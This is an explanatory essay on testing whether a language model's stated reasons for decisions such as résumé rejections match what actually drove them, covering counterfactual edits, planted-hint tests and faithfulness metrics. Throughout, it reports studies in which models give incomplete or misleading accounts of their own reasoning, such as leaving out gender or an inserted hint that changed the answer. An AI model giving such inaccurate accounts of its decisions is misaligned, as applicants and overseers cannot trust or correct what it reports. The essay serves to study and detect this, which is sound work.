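# Testing whether a language model's stated reasons match how it reached its decision

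## What does it mean for a model's stated reason to be faithful?

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then trained further to follow instructions. Employers use such models to screen job applications, and lenders and hospitals can use them to assess loan requests and patient notes. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compares six forms the judgment can take in résumé screening, including a yes-or-no recommendation, a numerical score, a rating for each qualification and a ranking of several candidates. With any of these, the model can also write out a reason, called a rationale. The rationale may describe what led to the decision, or it may be a sensible sentence with little connection to it, and the wording can be identical in both cases.

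Suppose a woman applies for a post as team lead in a customer support department. Her résumé lists nine years of support work, a gap of fourteen months, and no job with "manager" in the title. The firm's screening model rejects her, giving the one-line reason that her résumé shows "no experience managing people". Both she and a careful recruiter would want to know whether the model actually rejected her for that reason.

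### How a decision and its reason come to be text

The model receives the job description, the screening instructions and the résumé as one string of tokens (words or fragments of words). It computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. This procedure produces both the decision "Reject", which takes a token or two, and the rationale, which takes another few dozen. There is no separate log of the decision for the rationale to draw on. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that such explanations are introspection.

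Engineers call the picking step sampling, and it is the first reason one résumé can get two different answers. If the model gives "reject" a probability of 0.6 and "advance" 0.4, it will advance the candidate in about four runs out of ten. When a model reasons at length first, chance enters at every token of the reasoning, so the odds of each decision can no longer be read from a single step. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely token.

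Even at temperature zero, commercial services give varying outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Servers process customers' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order in which the chip adds. When two tokens are nearly tied, the applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

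A model's hiring decisions can change between runs on identical input. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times each in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. The label (fit or not fit) differed from the CV's usual label in 5.6% of cases with GPT-6 Luna and 1.7% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Shortlists varied much more. Of the five CVs with the best average score in each candidate pool, 29.6% fell outside the top five in an average run of Luna and 18.3% in an average run of Sol, partly because coarse scores produced ties at the cut-off. Employers can't lower the temperature to reduce this variation, because these models accept only the default temperature while their reasoning is on. The study also included two "decision models", which return probabilities and no text. Their results were almost or entirely stable, but they offer no rationale to test.

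### Reasoning before the answer, reasons after it, and summaries

Because each token depends on the ones before it, the order of decision and rationale matters. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, writes the two basic orders as follows, with $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}$ for the decision, $z$ for the rationale, and a tilde meaning "drawn from":

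$$\text{predict, then explain:}\quad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

$$\text{explain, then predict:}\quad z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$$

If a model writes its decision before its reason, the reason is a post-hoc rationale. It cannot have caused the decision, because it did not exist yet, but it can still describe the decision correctly. If the model writes its reasoning first, that text is called a chain of thought. The answer can then depend on the reasoning, but testing is needed to find out whether it does. An employer may set the order without noticing, by using a template that puts the "decision" field above or below the "reason" field.

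Many current models complicate this by reasoning out of sight before they respond. OpenAI's developer guide describes reasoning tokens that come before the response and confirms that its service does not return their text. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning, and for many of its models it returns no summary by default. According to the 2025 version of its documentation, *Extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the model doing the reasoning does not see it. A summary can therefore leave out a factor that the reasoning included, even if the reasoning itself was faithful.

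The line the applicant received is a post-hoc rationale, because it came after the decision in the visible output. There may also be a chain of thought behind it that neither she nor the employer can read.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

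A rationale can be plausible, faithful, both or neither. Rejecting an applicant for a team lead job because she lacks experience leading people is plausible, and if that is why the model rejected her, the rationale is also faithful. If the model actually marked her down for the fourteen-month gap, the same rationale is plausible but unfaithful. A recruiter would find the rationale "the résumé has two columns" absurd, but language models can react to spacing and punctuation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, and if the layout determined the decision, that rationale is faithful. Citing her lack of a driving licence would be neither plausible nor faithful if the job was a desk job and the missing licence had no effect on the decision.

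Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the ones to worry about. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it has legal consequences. A plausible explanation doesn't prompt anybody to check it, as an implausible one would, and reading it more closely will not reveal whether it is faithful.

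A model's stated reason can be faithful to its decision even if it is wrong about the person being judged. Suppose a job applicant had run the evening shift for two years, but her résumé described this in an unusual way, so the model missed it and rejected her for lack of management experience. Giving that as the reason would be faithful, even though she has the experience. If she had never managed anyone but this didn't affect the decision, the same reason would be accurate about her but unfaithful.

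A stated reason can also be consistent with the model's input and other outputs without being faithful. Roy and colleagues checked whether a screening model's decision, qualification ratings and stated reasons agreed with one another and with the résumé, and often they did not. Such contradictions are worth catching, but their absence proves less. Roy and colleagues say that their check does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

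Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A one-line rationale leaves out most of the computation behind it, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any such approximation will misdescribe the model on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs, or even for a single input, which is what the applicant cares about.

### Leaving out what counted, citing what did not

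*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an incomplete rationale, which omits a factor that influenced the decision, from an unsound one, which cites a factor that did not. The input contains a set of concepts, $C(x)$, which for the applicant includes her years of experience, the gap, her name and the lack of a management post. The rationale $E$ credits a subset of these, $\mathrm{cr}(E)$, with influencing the answer. The rationale is complete if no concept outside $\mathrm{cr}(E)$ has a causal effect on the answer, and sound if every concept inside $\mathrm{cr}(E)$ does.

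A model's explanation can be incomplete, leaving out a factor that affected its decision. In a 2025 study by Matton and colleagues, an old model, GPT-3.5, chose between two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good traits. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders but kept the ages and traits the same, it picked A, now the woman, 70% of the time, so gender clearly affected its choice. Yet the model attributed its choice to traits or skills in about 85% of trials, to age in more than 60%, and to gender in none.

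Crediting a factor means giving it as a reason for the decision. If a rationale for rejecting an applicant merely repeats "after a fourteen-month gap" while describing her career, it has not credited the gap as grounds for rejection. This distinction matters because an explanation can look complete by copying the whole input, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, without showing the reader which factors counted. A useful rationale has to leave out the factors that made no difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this a rule for cases where researchers insert a factor into the input. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted factor if and only if it changed the decision.

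### Describing the decision and causing it

So far, "faithful" has meant that the text describes the process, which Siegel and colleagues call explanatory faithfulness. Some research on chains of thought requires instead that the answer depend on the text. Causal faithfulness requires both, so only text that comes before the answer can have it. The applicant's post-hoc line can therefore be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

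An answer can depend on a chain of thought that doesn't accurately describe how the model reached it. Suppose a model's reasoning about a job applicant's résumé is negative from the first sentence because of her name, dwells on her missing management experience, and ends in a rejection. Deleting the reasoning might well remove the rejection, which would show that the answer depended on the text. But the text never mentions her name, which determined what kind of reasoning followed. Siegel and colleagues raise a stranger possibility, that a model could come to use words differently from how people use them. The text would then help produce the answer without meaning what a reader takes it to mean.

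The opposite mismatch also happens. A capable model may not need written steps for an easy case. If it would have rejected the applicant with or without the reasoning, the reasoning didn't affect the decision, though it may still name the right factor. They conclude that researchers should measure the two properties separately. The difference between these properties explains why some of the tests change the application while others change the reasoning.

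### Why there is no answer key

We can't yet look up a model's true reason and compare it with the stated one. If the model's weights are available, we can inspect every multiplication behind the rejection, but nobody can reliably translate those billions of numbers into a sentence like "because she has not managed people". Sun concludes that every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

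Human judges cannot tell whether a model's stated reason is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Reasons written by experts do not help either, because they record what should have decided the case, and a faithful account of a bad decision would differ from them. Asking the model again produces another rationale that needs the same check. Researchers who need correct answers for training therefore construct their own. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, used a method that estimates how much parts of the input contributed to the output, and called the result "pseudo-ground truth".

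The remaining option is to test what the rationale implies. If the model rejected her because of the missing experience, certain other things should be true, and we can check some of them. Finding that one is false counts against the rationale, while finding that it is true shows only that the rationale has survived one attempt to refute it, which is far from proof. As Jacovi and Goldberg note of tests that compare similar inputs, a single bad case can refute, while a proof might require checking the entire input space.

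Even tests that refute a stated reason rest on the assumption that similar inputs receive similar decisions when the reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that removing a comma can change a language model's output, and that one run is not definitive evidence of anything. I think these are objections to careless testing more than to testing itself, but they apply to any single edit, so a tester has to repeat runs and make irrelevant edits for comparison.

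Parcalabescu and Frank raised a deeper objection in 2023, arguing that many of these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, because the tests never examine its inner workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing part of the input shifts the output distribution, the model's reasoning does depend on that part in that context. This seems right, but it shows only that the part mattered, not how the model used it. Siegel and colleagues add that examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee a correct account either, citing a method for finding what a model "knows" from its internal activations that later work showed often picked up unrelated features.

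### Four accounts of one rejection

At least four accounts fit the line the applicant received.

1. The missing experience was decisive. With people management on her résumé and everything else unchanged, the model would have advanced her.
2. It was one of several factors. Perhaps the gap counted as well, in which case the rationale is sound but incomplete. An awkward version of this account is that either defect was enough by itself. Repairing one would then change nothing, although both had weighed against her.
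3. Something unmentioned decided, such as the gap, her name or the layout, and the lack of management experience had no effect. The rationale is both unsound and incomplete.
4. The outcome was close to chance, and another run might have advanced her.

The fourth account is plausible mainly for borderline applicants. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports running one decision model five times on the same grading tasks. On one dataset, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of these were cases with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A model that writes text does not give this probability by default, so an applicant cannot tell from her rejection how close the decision was.

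Some of these accounts can be true at once. The missing experience might have lowered her chance of passing from near certain to about even, and chance then decided against her. Whether that makes the experience "the reason" depends on how one measures influence. Siegel and colleagues point out that a test which looks only for a changed decision registers a shift in probability from 49% to 51% but misses one from 1% to 49%. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, which is about models that explain human choices, Wang (2026) asks anyone who names several causes to say whether they compete or combine. It is fair to ask the same of a model explaining its own decision, and "no experience managing people" does not meet that requirement.

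Each test below checks one consequence that a faithful rationale should have. Some of these consequences concern the applicant's own file, and others concern different applicants. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests the second kind by measuring simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read the rationale can predict the model's decisions on other inputs.

| Test | Consequence it checks |
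|---|---|
| Edit one feature of the application | The rationale cites the feature if the edit changes the decision, and otherwise leaves it out |
| Submit paired applications that differ in one attribute | If the two decisions differ, the rationales cite that attribute |
| Repair the stated defect | A favourable decision becomes more likely |
| Cut short or corrupt the written reasoning | The answer changes, if it depended on that reasoning |
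| Ask an observer to predict other decisions | The observer predicts better with the rationale than without it |
| Compare reasons across applicants | The same defect counts against other applicants for the same post |
| Look inside the model | Internal activity that represents the cited factor contributes to the decision |

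## Can a reader tell a faithful reason from a merely convincing one?

The easiest way to check a stated reason is to show it to somebody who knows the work. A firm could give an experienced recruiter the team lead application, the rejection and the stated reason, "no experience managing people", and ask her to rate the reason from 1 to 5. A hospital could ask a clinician to rate the reason given for a diagnosis. Either could use a second language model as the rater instead.

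Suppose two screening models reject the applicant and both write that she lacks management experience. The first would have advanced her if she had managed people. The second marked her down for the fourteen-month gap and would have rejected her even with management experience. Only the first model's rationale is faithful, but even a skilled recruiter has no basis for rating the two differently, because the résumé, decision and sentence are the same in both cases. The models would have made different decisions if the résumé had included management experience, but the recruiter hasn't seen those decisions.

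A reader can only compare a model's stated reason with the reason she would have given herself. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that such judgments measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. They also reject the indirect test of whether people make better decisions when they have the explanations. As a counterexample, they imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and perform better, even though the highlighting never reflects how the model reached an answer.

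A reader's expertise does affect how they rate an explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical wording may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning in it. But the model may have based its decision on that flawed reasoning, in which case the explanation is still faithful. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of three leading closed models on medical tasks, collected ratings from clinicians and laypeople. It also tested the models by changing their inputs, which, unlike ratings, can reveal what influenced their decisions.

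### Reasons that resemble human reasons

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured both how closely models' rationales resembled human reasons and how faithful they were. The models they used are now old. Each rationale was a list of words picked from the input. One task was to decide whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the other was to identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography. The researchers obtained the words either by asking the model which ones mattered (prompting) or by calculating each word's importance from the model's internals (attribution).

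The words the model picked when prompted overlapped more with those human annotators had marked than the words picked by attribution methods did. On the biographies, with every method picking the same number of words, the best prompt for Llama-3-8B scored 59 out of 100 for overlap with the annotators, compared with 39 for the best attribution method and 22 for random words.

To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the chosen words and counted how often the model's answer changed. At first this test was useless on the sentence task, because two of the models changed fewer than 3% of their answers even when the whole input was masked. After the researchers trained the models on the tasks, masking the words chosen by the best attribution method changed 53% of Mistral-7B's answers on the sentence task, compared with 40% for the words chosen by the better prompt. The gaps on the biographies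 were small, and for Llama-3 the prompted words had slightly more effect. In general, though, the rationales that looked more human were less faithful.

In the same experiment, people's judgment was a better guide to which words affected the models' answers than the models' own reports were. For all three trained models on both tasks, masking the words annotators had marked changed more answers than masking the words the models named when prompted. This is probably because the researchers had just trained the models to answer correctly, and the annotators had marked the words that justify the correct answer. A recruiter's sense of what matters should likewise be a fair guide to a screening model that screens well. But the applicant wants to know whether this model screens well or instead penalises a career gap.

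### Readers can agree and be wrong

Readers rarely find out whether they have guessed a model's workings correctly. For *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) built a quiz with known right answers. They took the reasoning that two open models had written for school maths problems, deleted one sentence, and let the model rewrite a later one. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty graduates then answered 50 questions each, choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced a given later one. They averaged 29% correct, where guessing would give 25%. The best scored 48%, and spending longer on a question did not help.

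In one question, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints made no difference, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. A reader would expect the sentence with the length to matter, as it would in a human argument, but the model could still find the length in the problem itself.

On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same option, and that option was right only 40% of the time. The quiz was about maths, and about how sentences influence other sentences rather than the final answer, so its error rate does not carry over to hiring. But the participants' frequent agreement on wrong answers is still a warning, because researchers often treat agreement between raters as a sign that their labels are sound.

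In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought and label each one faithful or unfaithful. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, most often skipped steps and selective explanation. The experts discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Their final agreement, corrected for chance, was between 81 and 97 on a scale where 100 is perfect. This shows that two trained people can apply the same criteria consistently, but not that the criteria identify reasoning that failed to produce the answer.

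Some evidence suggests that the experts' labels partly reflect something other than faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful had led to wrong answers. It also compared the labels with a test that deletes steps and measures how much the answer changes. Answers depended more on the steps in chains the experts had called unfaithful than in the others, the reverse of what the test's designers would expect. The comparison alone doesn't show whether the experts or the test was wrong.

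Sometimes a reader can't tell from the explanation alone. Angdembay and colleagues describe a case in which Llama-3.1-8B got a maths problem wrong, then received a hint pointing to the right answer. It wrote a coherent derivation of that answer without mentioning the hint.

### Model judges

A model judge works from the same text as a human reviewer. Angdembay and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to score the chains in *FaithCoT-Bench* for unfaithfulness. They report AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain is scored as more unfaithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judge reached 0.78 overall, 0.83 where the answer was right and 0.68 where it was wrong. These are respectable figures, but the labels also came from reading the chains, so the figures measure how well the judge agrees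 with two other readers.

Other researchers give judges tasks they can solve from the text alone. *C2-Faith* (2026) inserts an illogical step into sound reasoning, or deletes some steps, and asks judges to find the error or gap. This tests whether the reasoning is coherent, but an invented rationale can be fully coherent.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice missing grounds in decisions that follow written rules, such as whether a policy covers a claim. A justification counted as complete if it stated every ground the rules required, whether or not it stated everything that influenced the model. Six models wrote the justifications, and on average 40% of those given for correct decisions were incomplete. Although the judges could see the rules and the facts of each case, the best of 18 existing evaluators separated complete from incomplete justifications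 for correct decisions with an AUROC of only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.56. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 98% of the complete justifications but caught only 10% of the incomplete ones.

The standard was strict, since a justification that gave only one decisive reason could count as incomplete. But the judges' instructions stated this rule, and a model that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task reached 0.69, so the text did contain clues that the other judges missed.

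How well a judge spots unhelpful explanations can depend heavily on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had three model judges rate explanations of denials under fixed rules, such as those for US public housing. One family had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified them. An explanation that named only the assets was true, but a family that acted on it would be turned down again. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that could not (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether changing the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97, but the weakest judge reached only 0.67.

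A capable judge can therefore do well when the answer follows from the rules and the file. Nobody has such rules for the model that rejected the team lead applicant, so no judge can work out from her résumé whether the model would have advanced her if she'd had management experience.

### Following the model is not the same as checking it

Employers often keep a person involved in hiring to catch the model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how independent of the model such a person's judgment is. They had 528 people complete 1,526 résumé-screening exercises across 16 occupations. Each exercise had five candidates: two white and two non-white men with similar qualifications, and one unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three. In some exercises they saw simulated AI recommendations, which the researchers had biased by race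 to varying degrees.

Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the recommendations for high-status jobs went only to white candidates or only to non-white candidates, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. For low-status jobs the figure was about 85%. Under milder bias, the researchers found no significant difference between participants' choices and the recommendations. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant sometimes shifted towards them.

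The design probably made recommendations easy to follow, because participants had to pick an uneven number from two equally qualified pairs and could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The experiment measured reliance on recommendations and did not ask anyone to detect an unfaithful reason. Still, it suggests that a recruiter who sees "Reject" before she forms a view may approve the rationale partly because she has already accepted the decision. A well-written reason may add to this effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

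### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Ratings do measure things that matter to an applicant. A reviewer can tell whether a reason is clear and relevant to the job, and whether the facts it cites are in the file. If the applicant's rationale had been "no customer support experience", her nine years in support would have refuted it, and the firm should have reopened the case. She would deserve a second look whether or not the reason was faithful, so the firm would not need to find that out first. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using rationales this way, as arguments for a person to evaluate.

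Wang makes a similar distinction for models that explain human decisions. High plausibility ratings show that a model can generate rationales, but showing that it can explain a decision requires evidence that its account tracks what produced the decision. The same standard fits a model's account of its own decision, and Wang's argument suggests a simple control. A researcher could give the résumé and the word "Reject" to a different model, which had no part in the decision, and ask it for a reason. If recruiters rate that reason as highly as the original, their ratings reflect good writing and knowledge of the job, and are not evidence that the screening model explained its decision. Other evidence could still show that it did, such as the finding in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models' explanations help observers predict their other decisions.

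If the recruiter approves the line "no experience managing people", her approval shows that she sees no management post on the résumé and considers this a sensible reason to reject a would-be team lead. She could approve it just as readily if the missing experience had decided the case alone, if the gap in the applicant's work history had also counted, if that gap had decided everything, or if another run would have advanced the applicant. To tell these possibilities apart, somebody has to run the model again, and most of them also require changing the résumé first.

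## How can editing the input expose a factor the reason leaves out?

Suppose the firm suspects that its model rejected the team lead applicant because of the fourteen-month gap in her résumé. It can make a copy without the gap and see whether the model decides differently. Such a change to one feature is a counterfactual edit, and the basic test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original résumé many times, since a single result may be due to chance, and record every decision and reason.
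2. Remove the gap from a copy and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the model on the copy equally often.
4. Compare how often she advances with the gap and without it.
5. If the rates clearly differ, check whether the reasons for rejecting the original cite the gap.

If the candidate advances in 4 of 50 runs with the gap and 35 of 50 without it, the gap affected the decision, and reasons that mention only management experience are incomplete. If the rates are about equal, the test gives no reason to fault the omission. Neither result shows whether the missing management experience also mattered, which would take a separate edit to test.

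### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) automated this test for small language models. In one task, the model decided whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither", explaining that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the model switched to "contradiction", which was sensible because the first suit was black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the word "blue", which had changed the answer.

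The researchers used a second neural network to propose insertions, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. On a set of common-sense questions, at least one insertion changed the worst model's answer for 67% of inputs. The explanation omitted the inserted word in 88% of those cases, so the test caught an unfaithful explanation for 59% of all inputs. The highest rates on the other two datasets were 37% and 52%.

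Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. A tester who tries more insertions is likely to find more changed answers. The test also applies to the explanation of the edited input, not the original. If the firm added "award-winning" to the applicant's résumé and found that the word changed the decision but was missing from the model's explanation, this would show that the model can give incomplete reasons, but the reason the applicant received was for a résumé without that word.

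### Planting a hint

A hint test adds something to the prompt that points to a particular answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that nudged them towards wrong answers. In some prompts, the right option in every worked example was "A". Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought almost never mentioned the nudge. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%.

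Chen and colleagues counted only questions where adding the hint had changed the answer to the hinted one. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, so they corrected for chance. Luo and colleagues, who reuse the measure, define it in a form that comes to this:

$$\text{verbalisation} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\times\frac{\text{changed answers whose explanation cites the hint}}{\text{all answers that changed to the hinted one}},\; 1\right\}$$

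The factor $\alpha$ corrects for answers that changed by chance. If 100 answers changed and about 20 of them would have changed without the hint, $\alpha$ is 0.8. If 18 explanations cite the hint, the score is 18/80, or 22.5%.

Newer small models do no better. In 2026, Luo and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, the explanation cited the hint 22.5% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B. They counted an explanation only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer, not if it mentioned the hinted option and argued against it. When they told the models to ignore any opinion the user expressed, the hint still changed some answers, but the explanations for those answers cited it only 2% of the time for Qwen and never for Gemma. Telling a screening model to disregard gender might likewise remove gender from its stated reasons more than from its hiring decisions.

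This test must count only cases where the edit changed the model's answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted hints to wrong answers in exam questions for 11 models. With an ordinary prompt, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in only 20.7% of trials, ranging from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 57% for Qwen3-235B. But this figure includes trials where the model ignored the hint, and a faithful explanation may omit a hint that the model ignored. Across the ordinary prompt and another that announced monitoring, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in 3,008 trials, but they had chosen the hinted answer in only 382 of them. Mehta also detected acknowledgements by keyword, counting even common phrases such as "note that".

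In one of Mehta's controls, the prompt told models to report any hints they noticed, and the models reported hints in 68% of trials that contained none. An employer who asks a model to list everything that influenced it should therefore expect some false entries.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models cite such cues significantly more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives.

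Hints are convenient because the tester knows what she planted, but a résumé seldom contains a sentence recommending a decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that improved results by 35 points in hint tests but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They start instead with odd behaviour on ordinary prompts and edit the prompts to look for its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match how it used them. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. An investigation like this runs 5 to 15 experiments and costs about one or two dollars, so a firm could afford one for a disputed rejection.

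### Counting how far the decision moved

The simple test misses edits that shift the probabilities without changing the answer, and an explanation can pass it by copying the whole input. Siegel and colleagues fixed both problems by measuring how far each edit shifts the probabilities and checking whether explanations mention influential edits more often than unimportant ones.

They measure the shift by total variation distance. If $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after the edit, then

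$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

With two possible answers, the distance is the change in the probability of either one. If an edit raises the applicant's chance of advancing from 0.08 to 0.70, the distance is 0.62. Siegel and colleagues then give each explanation a 1 if it mentions the inserted word and a 0 if it doesn't, and compute the correlation between distance and mention over many edits. A score near 1 means that explanations mention the words that mattered and omit the rest. A score of 0 means that whether an explanation mentions a word is unrelated to how much the word mattered.

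The two methods can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. These are the results for Llama 2 70B, an old model, when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Task | Unfaithful by the simple test | Correlation of influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24% | 0.08 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29% | 0.41 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense | 70% | 0.17 |

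The five-option questions look best on the simple test but worst on the correlation. Their explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

The correlation doesn't account for how an explanation uses a word. In one example, the model had to judge whether the horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" moved the model's probabilities by 0.7, and the model explained that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny". The explanation scores well because it mentions an influential word. Its logic is poor, but the model may well have reached its answer that way.

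### From words to concepts

A rationale for a hiring decision usually refers to experience or skills, and seldom to a single adjective. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore edit concepts, such as a candidate's age or a patient's vital signs. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes versions that each change or remove one of them. The model under test answers every version 50 times, and GPT-4o then records which concepts are given as reasons in its explanations.

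Each concept gets two scores. The causal concept effect, CE, measures how far the answers move when the concept changes. For a question $x$ and a concept $C_m$ whose current value is $c_m$, it is the average over the set $\mathcal{C}'_m$ of alternative values:

$$\text{CE}(x, C_m) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'_m|}\sum_{c'_m \in \mathcal{C}'_m} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c_m \to c'_m})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

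Here $Y$ is the answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the probability that an explanation cites the concept as an influence on the answer. It is defined as an average over the original question and its edited versions, but Matton and colleagues used only explanations of the original in their main experiments.

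The faithfulness of the model on that question is the Pearson correlation between the two scores across all its concepts:

$$F(x) = \text{PCC}\big(\text{CE}(x), \text{EE}(x)\big)$$

The score is high when the explanations most often cite the concepts that affect the answer most, and negative when they tend to cite the concepts that affect it least.

The nursing example described earlier shows the arithmetic. GPT-3.5 chose candidate A 26% of the time as a man and 70% as a woman, so the divergence of the new answers from the old is

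$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.693 - 0.271 \approx 0.42 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. For comparison, a rise from 26% to 36% would have given 0.02 nats. With 100 runs of each version, chance would rarely move the rate by more than about 13 points, so it is not a credible explanation for the 44-point change.

No explanation cited gender, so gender's EE is 0. Computing a faithfulness score for the question also requires the CEs of age and traits, which the gender swap doesn't measure.

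The model's explanations changed to justify choosing whichever candidate was the woman. In one run of the original question, the model said it chose B because only her description mentioned problem-solving. In a run of the swapped version, it said it chose A because at 54 she "likely has more life and work experience", though A was also 54 in the original. Matton and colleagues wrote the question to provoke such explanations and discarded runs where the model refused to choose, so the example shows that this failure happens but not how common it is.

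### Pooling across questions

Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model picks each answer. The divergence is especially unreliable because it becomes infinite if the model gives an answer to an edited version that it never gave in the original runs. Matton and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating all the questions together in a Bayesian hierarchical model, a statistical model that uses evidence about one question to inform the estimates for others.

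For each edit, the model compares the odds of an answer $y$ with those of a baseline answer $y_b$:

$$\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y_b)} = a_y + b_y I, \qquad b_y \sim N(0, \sigma_K)$$

$I$ is 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one, so $b_y$ is the shift the edit causes. Concepts in the same category $K$, such as identity, share the spread $\sigma_K$, which measures how large their effects tend to be. If identity edits change many answers in the dataset, the statistical model will keep a large but noisy estimate of gender's effect on one question. If they rarely do, it will pull that estimate towards zero. The distribution of effects is centred on zero because being a woman may help a candidate in one question and hurt her in another.

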